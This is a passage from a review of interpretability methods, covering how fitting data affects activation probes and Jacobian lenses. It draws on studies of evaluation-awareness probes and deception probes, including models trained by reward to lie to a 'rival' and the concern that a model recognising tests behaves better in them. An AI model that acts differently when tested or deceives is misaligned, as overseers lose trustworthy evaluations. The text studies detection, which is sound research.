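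A cue's scale matters because training penalises large weights. A cue that varies five times as much as the property needs a fifth of the weight to have the same effect, so the usual squared penalty on that weight is a twenty-fifth as large. Holstege and colleagues therefore recommend whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. On photographs of birds in which the background was a cue to the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on sentence pairs in which negation words were the cue. Whitening helps only when the cue varies more than the property, and it can't help with complete aliasing.

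More examples can make a probe worse. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, fitted probes to labelled conversations written by four language models. For probes of whether an assistant's reply follows the user's instruction, average AUROC on six separate test sets fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590 when Llama-3.3-70B wrote the conversations. It rose when any of the other three models wrote them. When the prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, AUROC with Llama's conversations rose too, from 0.803 to 0.879. One explanation for the fall is that the additional examples made the probe rely more on patterns in Llama's writing that happened to correlate with the label, although Checkervarty did not test this.

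### More examples or more kinds of example

A team that doubles its fitting set by adding a second dataset also brings in new topics, a new format and perhaps a different way of assigning labels. This can weaken cues such as length or format, because a cue that predicts the label in one dataset often fails to in another. To find out whether size or variety made the difference, a researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed.

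In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the number of fitting examples while keeping the same datasets. They fitted truth probes on Llama-2-7B-chat to 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, then tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds. Probes fitted to ten examples from each dataset (about 410 in total) did about as well as probes fitted to 800 from each (up to 32,800 in total).

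Adding more kinds of task raised accuracy. A probe fitted only to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was right 82% of the time on that dataset but only 54% of the time on the eight others, where guessing would give 50%. Fitting on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on those eight to 69%. The number of examples also grew, but variety is the more likely cause, because a far larger increase in examples from the same datasets made little difference.

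*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes 640 probes for sabotage and deception on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. For each corpus size, the experimenters kept the number of examples fixed and drew them from 1 to 28 families of scenarios. With 6,000 examples, probes did better with more families, mostly in comparison with a single family. With 15,000, the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015, and with 39,000 by at most 0.005.

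Variety therefore seems to matter less once there are many examples, but the study could not test this with a single family. No family had more than 7,522 examples, so every large fitting set mixed several, and the comparison at 39,000 examples was between 14 families and 28. The results suggest that a few families are enough for this task, but they don't show whether 39,000 examples from one family would be.

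Checkervarty's experiments help explain why studies disagree about variety in fitting data. He divided each fitting set by kind of conversation, with one kind for each test set, and measured how well a probe fitted to one kind worked on the others. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the average AUROC on the other kinds was 0.98. For instruction-following probes, it was 0.80 with generated conversations and 0.59 with real ones.

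When fitted on a single kind of example, a probe needed about 7 examples to make half of its eventual improvement on high-stakes situations and about 11 on instruction-following. With a mixed set, the number stayed about the same for high-stakes situations but grew about fivefold for instruction-following. The instruction probes thus needed more data mainly because they needed separate examples of each of six kinds.

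New kinds of text can help a probe either by breaking the link between a cue and the label or by covering cases missing from the original corpus. Marks and Tegmark fitted truth probes to statements about cities, then added negated versions of the same statements. Accuracy rose on other datasets, but mostly on one that also contained negated sentences. The gain seems to come more from covering the word "not" than from measuring truth better in general.

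The results in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) are more consistent with probes relying on a cue that stopped working. Deception probes fitted to neutrally worded contrasts failed when the style of the text changed, but adding just four styles to the fitting set produced probes that also worked on styles outside it.

### Do probes for evaluation awareness read the format?

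Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises tests could behave better in them than it does elsewhere. Several research groups have looked for it with probes that separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) reported that such probes also work on datasets outside the fitting set. However, benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, often with lettered options, and users' messages rarely do, so a probe could separate the two by layout alone.

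Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether the layout could explain the results. She assembled four groups of prompts:

- questions from three standard benchmarks;
- opening messages that real users had sent to a chatbot;
- the same kind of user messages, rewritten by a language model as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems;
- the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing conversational reasoning, which stand in for evaluation in a casual format.

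The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user messages. Devbunova therefore sampled 1,076 user messages to match the lengths of 1,076 benchmark questions. She fitted linear probes to the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. The single-contrast probe used only benchmark questions and user messages, as in earlier work. The pooled probe used all four groups, so the format no longer revealed the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

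| Prompts | Label | Single-contrast probe | Pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The single-contrast probe's output matched the format rather than the label in both groups where the two conflicted, and the same happened at other layers from 8 to 31. Rewriting user messages in formal, academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than a serious tone.

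These results show that success on the usual contrast is weak evidence of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that the probe signal grows with model size. If format and label are correlated in the fitting data, that trend could partly reflect clearer representations of format in larger models.

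Someone defending the original claim could object that Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, which the model could not always know. A user message rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test, so a model that is aware of evaluations might well treat it as one. The first line of a casual dialogue contains little or nothing to suggest a test. On this view, a good probe of evaluation awareness should give the same answers as the single-contrast probe on both groups. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't restore the original evidence, since a probe that only detected the format would also give those answers.

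The same point casts doubt on the pooled probe. If the dialogue openings contain no sign of an evaluation, evaluation awareness can hardly explain the probe's perfect score on them. The probe may instead have learned to recognise the source of each prompt. Every casual evaluation prompt came from MuTual, and the same language model rewrote every benchmark-style deployment prompt. Devbunova tested the pooled probe on a held-out 20% of the same four groups, so the test could not rule this out. After one cue is decorrelated from the label, any others can still predict it. A test on new sources for all four groups would be more informative.

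### Do proficiency probes work on a new corpus?

Decorrelation requires a researcher to know the cue. When there are many possible cues, a simpler check is to leave a whole corpus out of the fitting data and test the probe on it. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan did this for language proficiency in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026). Earlier researchers had predicted learners' proficiency levels from model activations, usually within one dataset or language. Good predictions in that setting could mean that a model represents proficiency in general.

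Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan collected 6,049 essays by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay had a label on the European proficiency scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2, with the top two levels combined. They probed seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, using five types of linear and non-linear probe. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. For comparison, they fitted a predictor that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

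| Test essays | Average probe | Three surface measures |
|---|---|---|
| From the corpora used for fitting | 0.587 | 0.446 |
| From a corpus left out of fitting | 0.379 | 0.336 |

The probes' lead over the surface measures fell from 0.141 to 0.043. Some information about proficiency carried over to new corpora, but the probes added little to what the lengths alone could predict.

The fall must come from the contents of the fitting data, because the probes had about as many examples as before or more. In the first test, they used 80% of all the essays, or about 4,840. With one corpus left out, at least 5,000 essays remained, except when that corpus was Estonian, the largest, which left 4,697.

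Of the 806 Italian essays, 804 are at level B1 or below, while 373 of the 488 essays in one of the English corpora are at B2 or above. A probe can therefore use an essay's language, or a topic set for a particular exam, to narrow down the level without measuring how well the learner writes. These cues do not help it predict levels in a corpus that was not in the fitting data.

But a probe that didn't rely on a cue can also score lower on a new corpus, because the property itself may differ. A B1 essay in Estonian may show different strengths and weaknesses from one in English. The corpora also assign levels differently. Some use trained raters or exams, while one Portuguese corpus uses the level of the student's course. If "B1" means different things in two corpora, even a probe that predicts the levels in one perfectly would do badly on the other.

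Refitting a probe on the new corpus can help narrow down why it transferred poorly. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for whether a model's answers are correct transferred poorly between datasets, particularly for long answers, but worked well when fitted and tested on each dataset separately. The model therefore had the information in every dataset, and only the information's relation to the activations changed. The probes may have relied on a cue in their fitting data, or there may be a real difference between the datasets.

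Comparing models on the same data gives the defence stronger support. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth probes transfer much better between sycophantic lies and other kinds of falsehood in base models than in the chat models made from them. If the datasets are the same, their cues alone cannot easily explain the difference, so the additional training probably changed how the model represents these lies. The paper also gives a reason not to read too much into failed transfer. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted to one unusual kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds, yet a probe fitted to all the kinds together did well on every one. A single direction therefore worked for all of them, but fitting to the narrow set had not found it.

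### Aliasing between the truth and the expected answer

In these studies, the cue and the label differed in at least some of the available data. Truth probes often pose a harder problem. Researchers may fit them on conversations in which a model is expected to be honest, then apply them to conversations in which it deceives. A below-chance score on the deceptive conversations does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

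Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that aliasing can produce the same result. It uses a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so neither letter consistently stands for the truth.

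With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. Fitting a probe to the truth therefore means fitting it to exactly the same labels as a probe of the expected answer, and the result is a single probe with two possible names. With a rival, the two are always opposite. It follows that on rival trials

```
AUROC for the expected answer  =  1 − AUROC for the truth
```

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials across three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. When Jayabahu fitted probes on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, they scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the activations still contained the true bit.

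Aliasing does not always make a truth probe fail. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit, and probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. The fitting data are consistent with both readings, and which one holds on new trials depends on the model.

Size and composition changed together here too. The mixed fitting set had 700 trials and the ally set about half as many, and Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers. Having fewer examples might have reduced accuracy somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.006. Random errors in the weights pull the AUROC towards 0.5 on average, whereas these probes ranked almost every pair backwards in all three runs.

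A stronger objection to Jayabahu's result is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than something the model computed. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. This suggests that the model computed the bit, but none of the models deceived reliably in this version, so the evidence does not extend to models that deceive consistently.

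The second reply is that a probe that ranks truth and falsehood backwards has still failed as a lie detector, whatever the activations contain. That is correct, and the mixed probe is only a partial remedy because it needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have. Jayabahu also did not reproduce the below-chance scores that other researchers have published, some of which may come from real changes in the models. His result shows only that if the fitting data never separated the truth from the expected answer, a below-chance score does not establish that a representation has been lost.

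## Do lenses fitted without labels depend on their fitting texts?

A lens is fitted without labels, so it can't learn a cue that happens to match them. But most lenses include a map that researchers estimate from a sample of text, and a different sample gives a somewhat different map. Experiments so far suggest that the number of texts has little effect on broad results. The language of the texts has a much larger effect and can determine which word the lens ranks first.

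### From an activation to a list of words

A language model turns its final-layer activation into a prediction in two fixed steps. It normalises the activation, which rescales the numbers to a standard size, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Each row gives one token's score, so the matrix works like a large set of linear probes learned during the model's own training.

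The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies these two operations to the activation of an intermediate layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It needs no fitting texts because both operations come from the model itself. It assumes that activations have the same format at every layer. This assumption often fails in earlier layers, and the highest-scoring words then make little sense.

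Fitted lenses first convert the intermediate activation *h* into the final layer's format:

```
Logit lens:              scores = W_U · norm(h)
Regression-based lens:   scores = W_U · norm(A·h + b)
Jacobian lens:           scores = W_U · norm(J·h)
```

W_U and the normalisation come from the model. Researchers estimate only A and b, or J, from text, separately for each layer.

### Two ways to estimate the map

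Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, it learns the A and b that bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. A ridge translator is similar, but uses ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the final-layer activation from the intermediate one.

Regression has a drawback similar to the problem of cues in labelled probes. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, illustrates it with a model that is representing basketball. Regression best predicts what the model will represent at the final layer, including other concepts that tend to follow from basketball. If many fitting texts about basketball go on to mention Chicago, for example, the lens may give "Chicago" a high score for an activation that represents only "basketball".

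The Jacobian lens estimates the effect of a small change instead. It comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that the review assesses. To fit the lens, a researcher runs a text through the model and calculates how a tiny change to the activation at one position would change the final-layer activation at that position and every later one. These effects are derivatives, and a table of them is called a Jacobian. The researcher then averages the tables:

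```
J = average of  ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t)
    over all fitting texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t
```

The later positions matter because a model may represent a concept well before it outputs the word. According to the review, versions of the lens that use only the current position only slightly outperform the logit lens in quantitative tests.

In a single text, the derivative depends partly on how the model is using a concept at that point. Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts to remove this effect and keep the model's general tendency to output a word when the activation contains a certain direction. The average still depends on the texts used, because the rest of the model is not linear. If it were, the derivative would be the same in every text, and any corpus would give the same average.

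The two kinds of lens also need different amounts of text. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation, J has about 16.8 million entries per layer. A researcher can still estimate them from 100 texts, because each text provides a value for every entry and the researcher only has to average these values. The typical error in each entry is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent texts, however many entries there are. Regression has to separate the effects of 4,096 inputs that vary together. A hundred texts of 128 tokens contain 12,800 tokens, or about three per input, and neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

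### Reading words that the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens on 1,000 prompts sampled from text similar to a model's training corpus. They then looked at the highest-scoring words at each layer and position. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the top words included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. In safety tests, they found words such as "fake" and "fictional" and interpreted them as signs that the model recognised an evaluation.

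They concluded from many such readings, and from experiments that changed the activations, that language models keep a small set of representations that the models can report and reason with. They compared this set to the global workspace, from a theory of how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain. They also read English words from the intermediate layers while a model processed a Chinese prompt, and took this as evidence that the model does its intermediate computation in English.

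This last inference depends heavily on which word the lens ranks first. If that had been the Chinese word for the same concept, the evidence would have pointed to Chinese. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold when they vary the number of texts in the average. That addresses the number of texts but not their content. A lens that gives the same readings with 100 or 1,000 texts could still give different ones if it were fitted on another kind of text.

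### Changing only the fitting corpus

Four researchers at Cambridge tested this in *Sparse Readout Prism* by fitting separate Jacobian lenses on English, Chinese and German web pages. For each test prompt, they applied two lenses to the same activation, taken at the last position, and checked whether both ranked the same token first. They compared the English and Chinese lenses on 80 prompts and the English and German lenses on 90. Since the model and the activations did not change, any disagreement had to come from the lenses.

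On Ministral-3-8B, the researchers also measured how much a lens changes when it is refitted on different texts in the same language. They fitted two lenses in each language on separate sets of 100 texts of 128 tokens each. If the two English lenses had disagreed as often as an English and a Chinese one, the language of the texts would not have mattered. The table shows how often the lenses' top tokens differed at the four layers they tested on each model, from earliest to latest.

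| Lenses compared | Texts per lens | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral-3-8B** | | | | | |
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 100 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 100 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | | | | | |
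| English and Chinese | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| English and Chinese | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| English and German | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| English and German | 300 | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |

On Ministral, changing the language of the fitting texts changed the lens's top token for 64–100% of prompts, while refitting in the same language changed it for 1–10%. The Cambridge researchers call this dependence "corpus conditionality". English and German lenses also disagreed often, even after the researchers excluded words that look alike in both languages, so the effect is not limited to languages with different scripts.

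The evidence from Qwen is less complete because the researchers fitted only one lens per language and fit size, so they could not measure how much a lens varies when refitted. Random error is still unlikely to explain the disagreement between lenses. Increasing the number of texts from 100 to 300 should reduce that error by a factor of about 1.7, but the disagreement barely changed.

One example uses a Chinese prompt that gives Beijing as the capital of China and then asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the top-ranked token is "London" with the English lens and "伦敦" (London) with the Chinese lens. To measure how often the apparent language depended on the lens, the researchers found the most common script among each lens's top tokens across layers. On 39 of 80 prompts, it was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese lens. This split did not occur on control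 prompts whose answers were digits or names that are the same in both languages.

The split was less frequent with 300 fitting texts, but the overall rate of disagreement barely changed, so a researcher who reported only the overall rate would have missed this effect of fit size.

These results weaken the case that English words in a lens show that the model computes in English, but they don't disprove Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion. The Cambridge experiments used other models and fitted each lens on a single language, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used a broad sample. The review also cautions that English tokens may have larger rows in the unembedding matrix, which would make their scores vary more and bring them to the top more often. Its author still thinks the evidence as a whole favours English as the default, though perhaps not in Chinese models.

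The fitting texts in the Cambridge experiments differed in more than language. Chinese and English web pages differ in their topics and formats, and 128 tokens can hold different amounts of content in each language. Fitting the lenses on translations of the same documents would show how much of the disagreement comes from language alone.

### Different words with a shared meaning

"London" and "伦敦" mean the same thing, so counting them as a disagreement may exaggerate how much the two lenses differ. The Cambridge researchers tested this by breaking each token's score into parts. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each row of the unembedding matrix as a combination of a limited number of shared features. One feature might stand for insects, for instance, and contribute to the rows for "beetle" and "mosquito". If a row contains feature *i* with weight *z*, and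 *d* is the feature's direction, then

```
contribution of feature i to the token's score  =  z · (d · h′)
```

where *h′* is the activation after the lens has converted and normalised it. The same features serve for every lens on a model because they come from the unembedding matrix. The researchers call the feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, the dominant feature.

For the question about the UK's capital, "London" and "伦敦" have the same dominant feature. Across all 80 prompts at that layer, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 51% but had the same dominant feature on 75%. So on at least 26% of prompts, they gave different top tokens but had the same dominant feature.

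Translation explains only part of the disagreement, though. When the English and Chinese lenses chose different tokens, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral. At the earliest layer tested on Qwen, it was the same on only 26–28% of prompts.

A score depends on more than its dominant feature, so the researchers also compared the full lists of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. Similarity averaged 0.98–0.99 between two Ministral lenses fitted in the same language and about 0.70 between an English and a Chinese lens on either model. Pairs of different concepts from the same kind of task averaged below 0.10, so the 0.70 does not come simply from features that contribute to every token. Lenses fitted in different languages therefore agree on much of the content, but clearly less than lenses fitted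 in the same language.

This makes some readings safer than others. If a researcher only wants to know whether an activation is about London, either word is enough. The language of the word is much weaker evidence. Readings such as "fake" and "fictional" lie in between, because a corpus that often discusses tests might make such words more likely to rank highly. The Cambridge researchers propose testing this by varying how often the fitting texts discuss oversight while keeping the language and the activations fixed.

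### Why more texts of the same kind do not help

A small invented example shows how an average can favour one word for a concept. Suppose an activation holds the concept of London with a strength of 1. In English contexts, the concept raises the score of "London" by 1.0 and that of "伦敦" by 0.2. In Chinese contexts, the two effects are the other way round. In both, it raises the score of "Paris" by 0.1. Ignoring normalisation, the Jacobian lens gives these scores:

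| English share of the fitting texts | "London" | "伦敦" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Every lens in the table ranks both words for London above "Paris", but the top word depends on the mix of fitting texts. Adding more texts in the same proportions does not change the scores.

The example also shows that a result can be stable across refits and still depend on the corpus. A random sample of 100 texts from a corpus that is 80% English will almost never contain more Chinese texts than English ones, so "London" comes first nearly every time. If the corpus is evenly mixed, either language is equally likely to have more texts in the sample, so two refits would disagree about half the time. A balanced corpus may therefore make the lens less biased toward one language but make its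 top word vary more between refits.

If a pretraining-like sample is mostly English, this mechanism would make the lens favour English words whether or not the model computes in English. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts would not reveal the problem.

The type of lens also matters. On Qwen, the English and Chinese ridge translators disagreed on 91%, 94%, 78% and 24% of prompts at the four layers. Some of this may be refit variation, which could be larger for ridge translators than for a lens computed as an average, but the researchers did not measure it for ridge translators. When they fitted a Jacobian lens and a ridge translator on the same English corpus, the two disagreed on 49–92% of prompts. The English and Chinese Jacobian lenses disagreed about as much, so a comparison needs to use the same type of lens as well as the same texts.

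### How few texts are enough?

Fitting a Jacobian lens takes a lot of computation, because each text requires about as many backward passes through the model as there are numbers in an activation. On Qwen3.5-9B, the Cambridge researchers needed about 11 hours on one graphics processor for 100 prompts, and they estimate that 1,000 prompts would take about 110 hours. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to use small fitting sets.

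The reviewer found that the Jacobian lens "seems to work well with 10 prompts of 128 tokens" and reproduced the paper's core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. This supports using a small fitting set to generate hypotheses, which is where the reviewer expects the lens to be most useful, though with many false positives. This overall judgement does not show what share of the top tokens would change with ten different prompts. The random error in the average is about three times as large with 10 prompts as with 100.

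In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) varied the size of the fitting data over a much wider range. They adapted the Jacobian lens to models that process both images and text, and fitted it to Qwen3-VL-8B on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. For each fit, they compared the layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high for two layers if tokens with similar directions in one layer also have similar directions in the other.

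A lens fitted on a single prompt showed a broad division between early and late layers, and the pattern with 100 prompts closely resembled the one with 1,000. So 100 prompts seem to be enough for studying how this model's layers are organised. The comparison did not involve reading words from individual activations, so the lenses may still have given different top words.

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, give more detailed figures for a related lens that measures how different two images look. They used DINOv2-S, a vision model that represents each small patch of an image with 384 numbers. They used the derivatives to find the 64 directions in an early layer that most affect the model's output, then measured the distance between two images along only those directions.

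They tested the effect of fit size by comparing lenses fitted on fewer than 100 images with one fitted on 100. They measured the overlap between the lenses' directions, which is 1 if two sets of directions span the same space and about 0.17 on average for random directions. They also used a rank correlation to measure how well the resulting distances matched human judgements on two sets of images.

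| Fitting images | Overlap with the 100-image lens | Change in correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.877 | −0.00025 |
| 25 | 0.916 | +0.00037 |
| 50 | 0.963 | −0.00027 |

With 100 images, the correlation was 0.913, so using only 10 made practically no difference to the final result. But the lens itself did change (the overlap was 0.877), so a stable final score does not imply that every direction is stable.

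Saini and colleagues also split the 100 images into halves and fitted a lens to each half twice. The overlap with the full lens was between 0.935 and 0.963. These figures somewhat overstate the fit's stability, because each half is part of the full set. The overlap between lenses fitted to the two halves would better measure refit variation. All the images also came from one collection of photographs, so the test provides little evidence about medical scans or drawings.

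### Why broad patterns can be stable when single words are not

The results from Huang and Wang and from Saini and colleagues are compatible with the Cambridge findings, because a ranking of individual words is much more sensitive to small changes in the lens than an overall pattern is. Whether token *u* or token *v* ranks higher depends on the sign of

```
(w_u − w_v) · norm(J·h)
```

where w_u and w_v are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. If the two scores are close, a small change in J can reverse their order. For translations of the same word, much of the difference between the rows may reflect the language. A shift in that one direction could then change the top word on many prompts at once.

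The same shift might barely affect a measure of the whole lens. If two lenses share 63 of their 64 directions and their remaining directions are perpendicular, their overlap is 63/64, or 0.984. That would look like excellent agreement even if the direction they didn't share was the one that separates English from Chinese.

CKA can miss even larger changes, because it compares layers within one lens and doesn't change if all the directions in a layer rotate together. Two lenses could therefore show the same pattern across layers and still rank different words first. Neighbouring layers will also have some similarity whatever the fitting text, because each layer affects the output through the next one, so their derivatives share every later step. This may be why Huang and Wang could see the broad pattern with only one prompt.

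The image lens is also less sensitive to the mix of texts or images because it averages squared derivatives. Suppose a direction raises an output by 1 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The ordinary average is 0, so the Jacobian lens would show no effect. If the direction raised the output in 60% of contexts and lowered it in the rest, the average would be 0.2, and if it raised the output in only 40%, the average would be −0.2. The average of the squares is 1 in all three cases.

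How many texts are enough depends on the claim. Ten may be plenty for a distance that combines 64 directions over a whole image. On Ministral, 100 texts gave repeatable top-token readings within one language, but no number of English texts could show what a lens fitted on Chinese texts would have given.

### Comparing lenses that other people fitted

Downloaded lenses may have been fitted on different numbers of prompts. Suppose a researcher compares two models, using a lens fitted on 75 prompts for one and a lens fitted on 100 for the other. If the prompts come from the same corpus and have the same length, the random error in the first lens is only about 15% larger than it would be with 100 prompts. This is unlikely to affect patterns across layers, though it could change some top tokens where two scores are close.

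A difference in content is a greater risk. If the 75 prompts are English encyclopedia articles and the 100 are chats in several languages, the second model may appear to use more languages internally only because of its lens.

Prompt length also matters because longer prompts include effects on words much further ahead. This changes the quantity being averaged as well as the precision of the average.

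For models that take images, the weighting of positions within each prompt needs to match too. Image tokens often greatly outnumber text tokens, so a plain average over positions mostly reflects the images. Huang and Wang avoid this by giving equal total weight to the image tokens, the text tokens and the prompt's formatting tokens. A lens that used a plain average could give different readings even if it was fitted on the same prompts.

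## What if the compared models were trained on different amounts or kinds of text?

Even when two probes share a fitting set, researchers can misattribute a difference between their scores. Suppose one model was trained to translate and another to predict the next word, and the second was also trained on ten times as much text. If the second scores higher, its activations really do differ from the first's, but the extra text may have caused this rather than the training objective. Refitting the probes can't remove this confound because it lies in the models' training text, so researchers have to train the models again, which takes far more compute.

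### An early study that controlled both kinds of data

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared four training objectives using LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update an internal state. Language models predicted the next word, translation models turned English into German, skip-thought models predicted a neighbouring sentence, and autoencoders reproduced their input. Earlier researchers had compared objectives using models trained on different datasets, so it was unclear whether the objective or the data caused any difference.

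Zhang and Bowman trained every type of model on 1 million and 5 million sentences from the same English–German corpus. For the three objectives that don't need translations, they also trained on 15 million and 63 million sentences by adding English news discussions. They then fitted small neural networks to predict each word's part of speech, which has 45 possible tags, and its supertag, which describes how the word can combine with its neighbours and has 1,327 possible values.

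Their results show that comparing models trained on different amounts of text can mislead. The best skip-thought model reached 95.6% on parts of speech after training on 63 million sentences, and the best translation model reached 95.7% after 1 million. A researcher who compared only those two models would conclude that the objectives teach parts of speech equally well. When both objectives were trained on 1 million sentences, skip-thought scored 90.8% and translation scored 95.7%.

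This effect varies with the property being probed. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) reports that language models make about 90% of their gains on syntactic tasks within the first 10 million words, while semantic scores are still rising slightly after 100 million. Two models with very different training corpora could therefore get similar scores on syntactic tasks but different scores on semantic ones.

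Language models that read in both directions did best at every corpus size. With 1 million sentences, they scored 96.4% on parts of speech, compared with 96.0% for translation models with 5 million and 95.6% for skip-thought models with 63 million. The language models had less text in this comparison, so more text can't explain their lead. But their lead over translation is small and comes from one trained model per condition, so another random seed might change it. The objectives also differed in the feedback they provided. Zhang and Bowman note that language models receive feedback on every word, which may suit them to tests that label every word.

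### Untrained models as a baseline

Zhang and Bowman also probed LSTMs with random weights, and they repeated every probe with 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences. The table shows accuracy for the best LSTM layer of each type of model. The trained models in the table used 5 million training sentences.

| Model | Parts of speech, all labels | 10% | 1% | Supertags, all labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
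| Language model | 96.6 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoder | 92.1 | 89.6 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Untrained | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the labels, the untrained model was only 2.8 points behind the language model on parts of speech. With 1% of the labels, it was 19.5 points behind and did worse than guessing each word's most common tag. The number of labels also determined whether training an autoencoder seemed to help. The autoencoder scored below the untrained model on both tasks with all the labels, but above it on both with 1%.

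Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained LSTM mixes recent words together in a random but consistent way. A probe fitted on many labels can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags, but one fitted on few labels has not seen most of the combinations in the test set. To check this, they fitted probes to identify a neighbouring word from the LSTM's state, and probes on the untrained models did better than those on any trained model. The trained models' advantage in tagging therefore doesn't come from preserving the neighbouring words better.

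Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, observed that earlier researchers had needed to limit either the probe's data or its size to see a reasonable gap from random baselines. But limiting the data does not always reveal one. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports probes of six models that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. On sleep staging, the untrained versions of three models matched or beat the trained ones. Using only 10% of the labels shifted the gap in the trained model's favor by more than 0.02 in just 5 of 18 comparisons, and in three of those five the trained model was still not ahead.

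The same study shows why one untrained network is a weak baseline. Two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses 100 random versions of the language model BERT and treats the trained model's lead over them as the quantity of interest. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that emerged from training. It counts information as emergent only if the trained model has a lead over an untrained model with the same architecture.

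A trained model may have learned a great deal even if probes perform no better on it than on an untrained model. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules, both before and after training. The probes predicted every tested property almost as well before training as after, with differences of at most 0.036. Yet only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had changed it in ways these probes did not detect.

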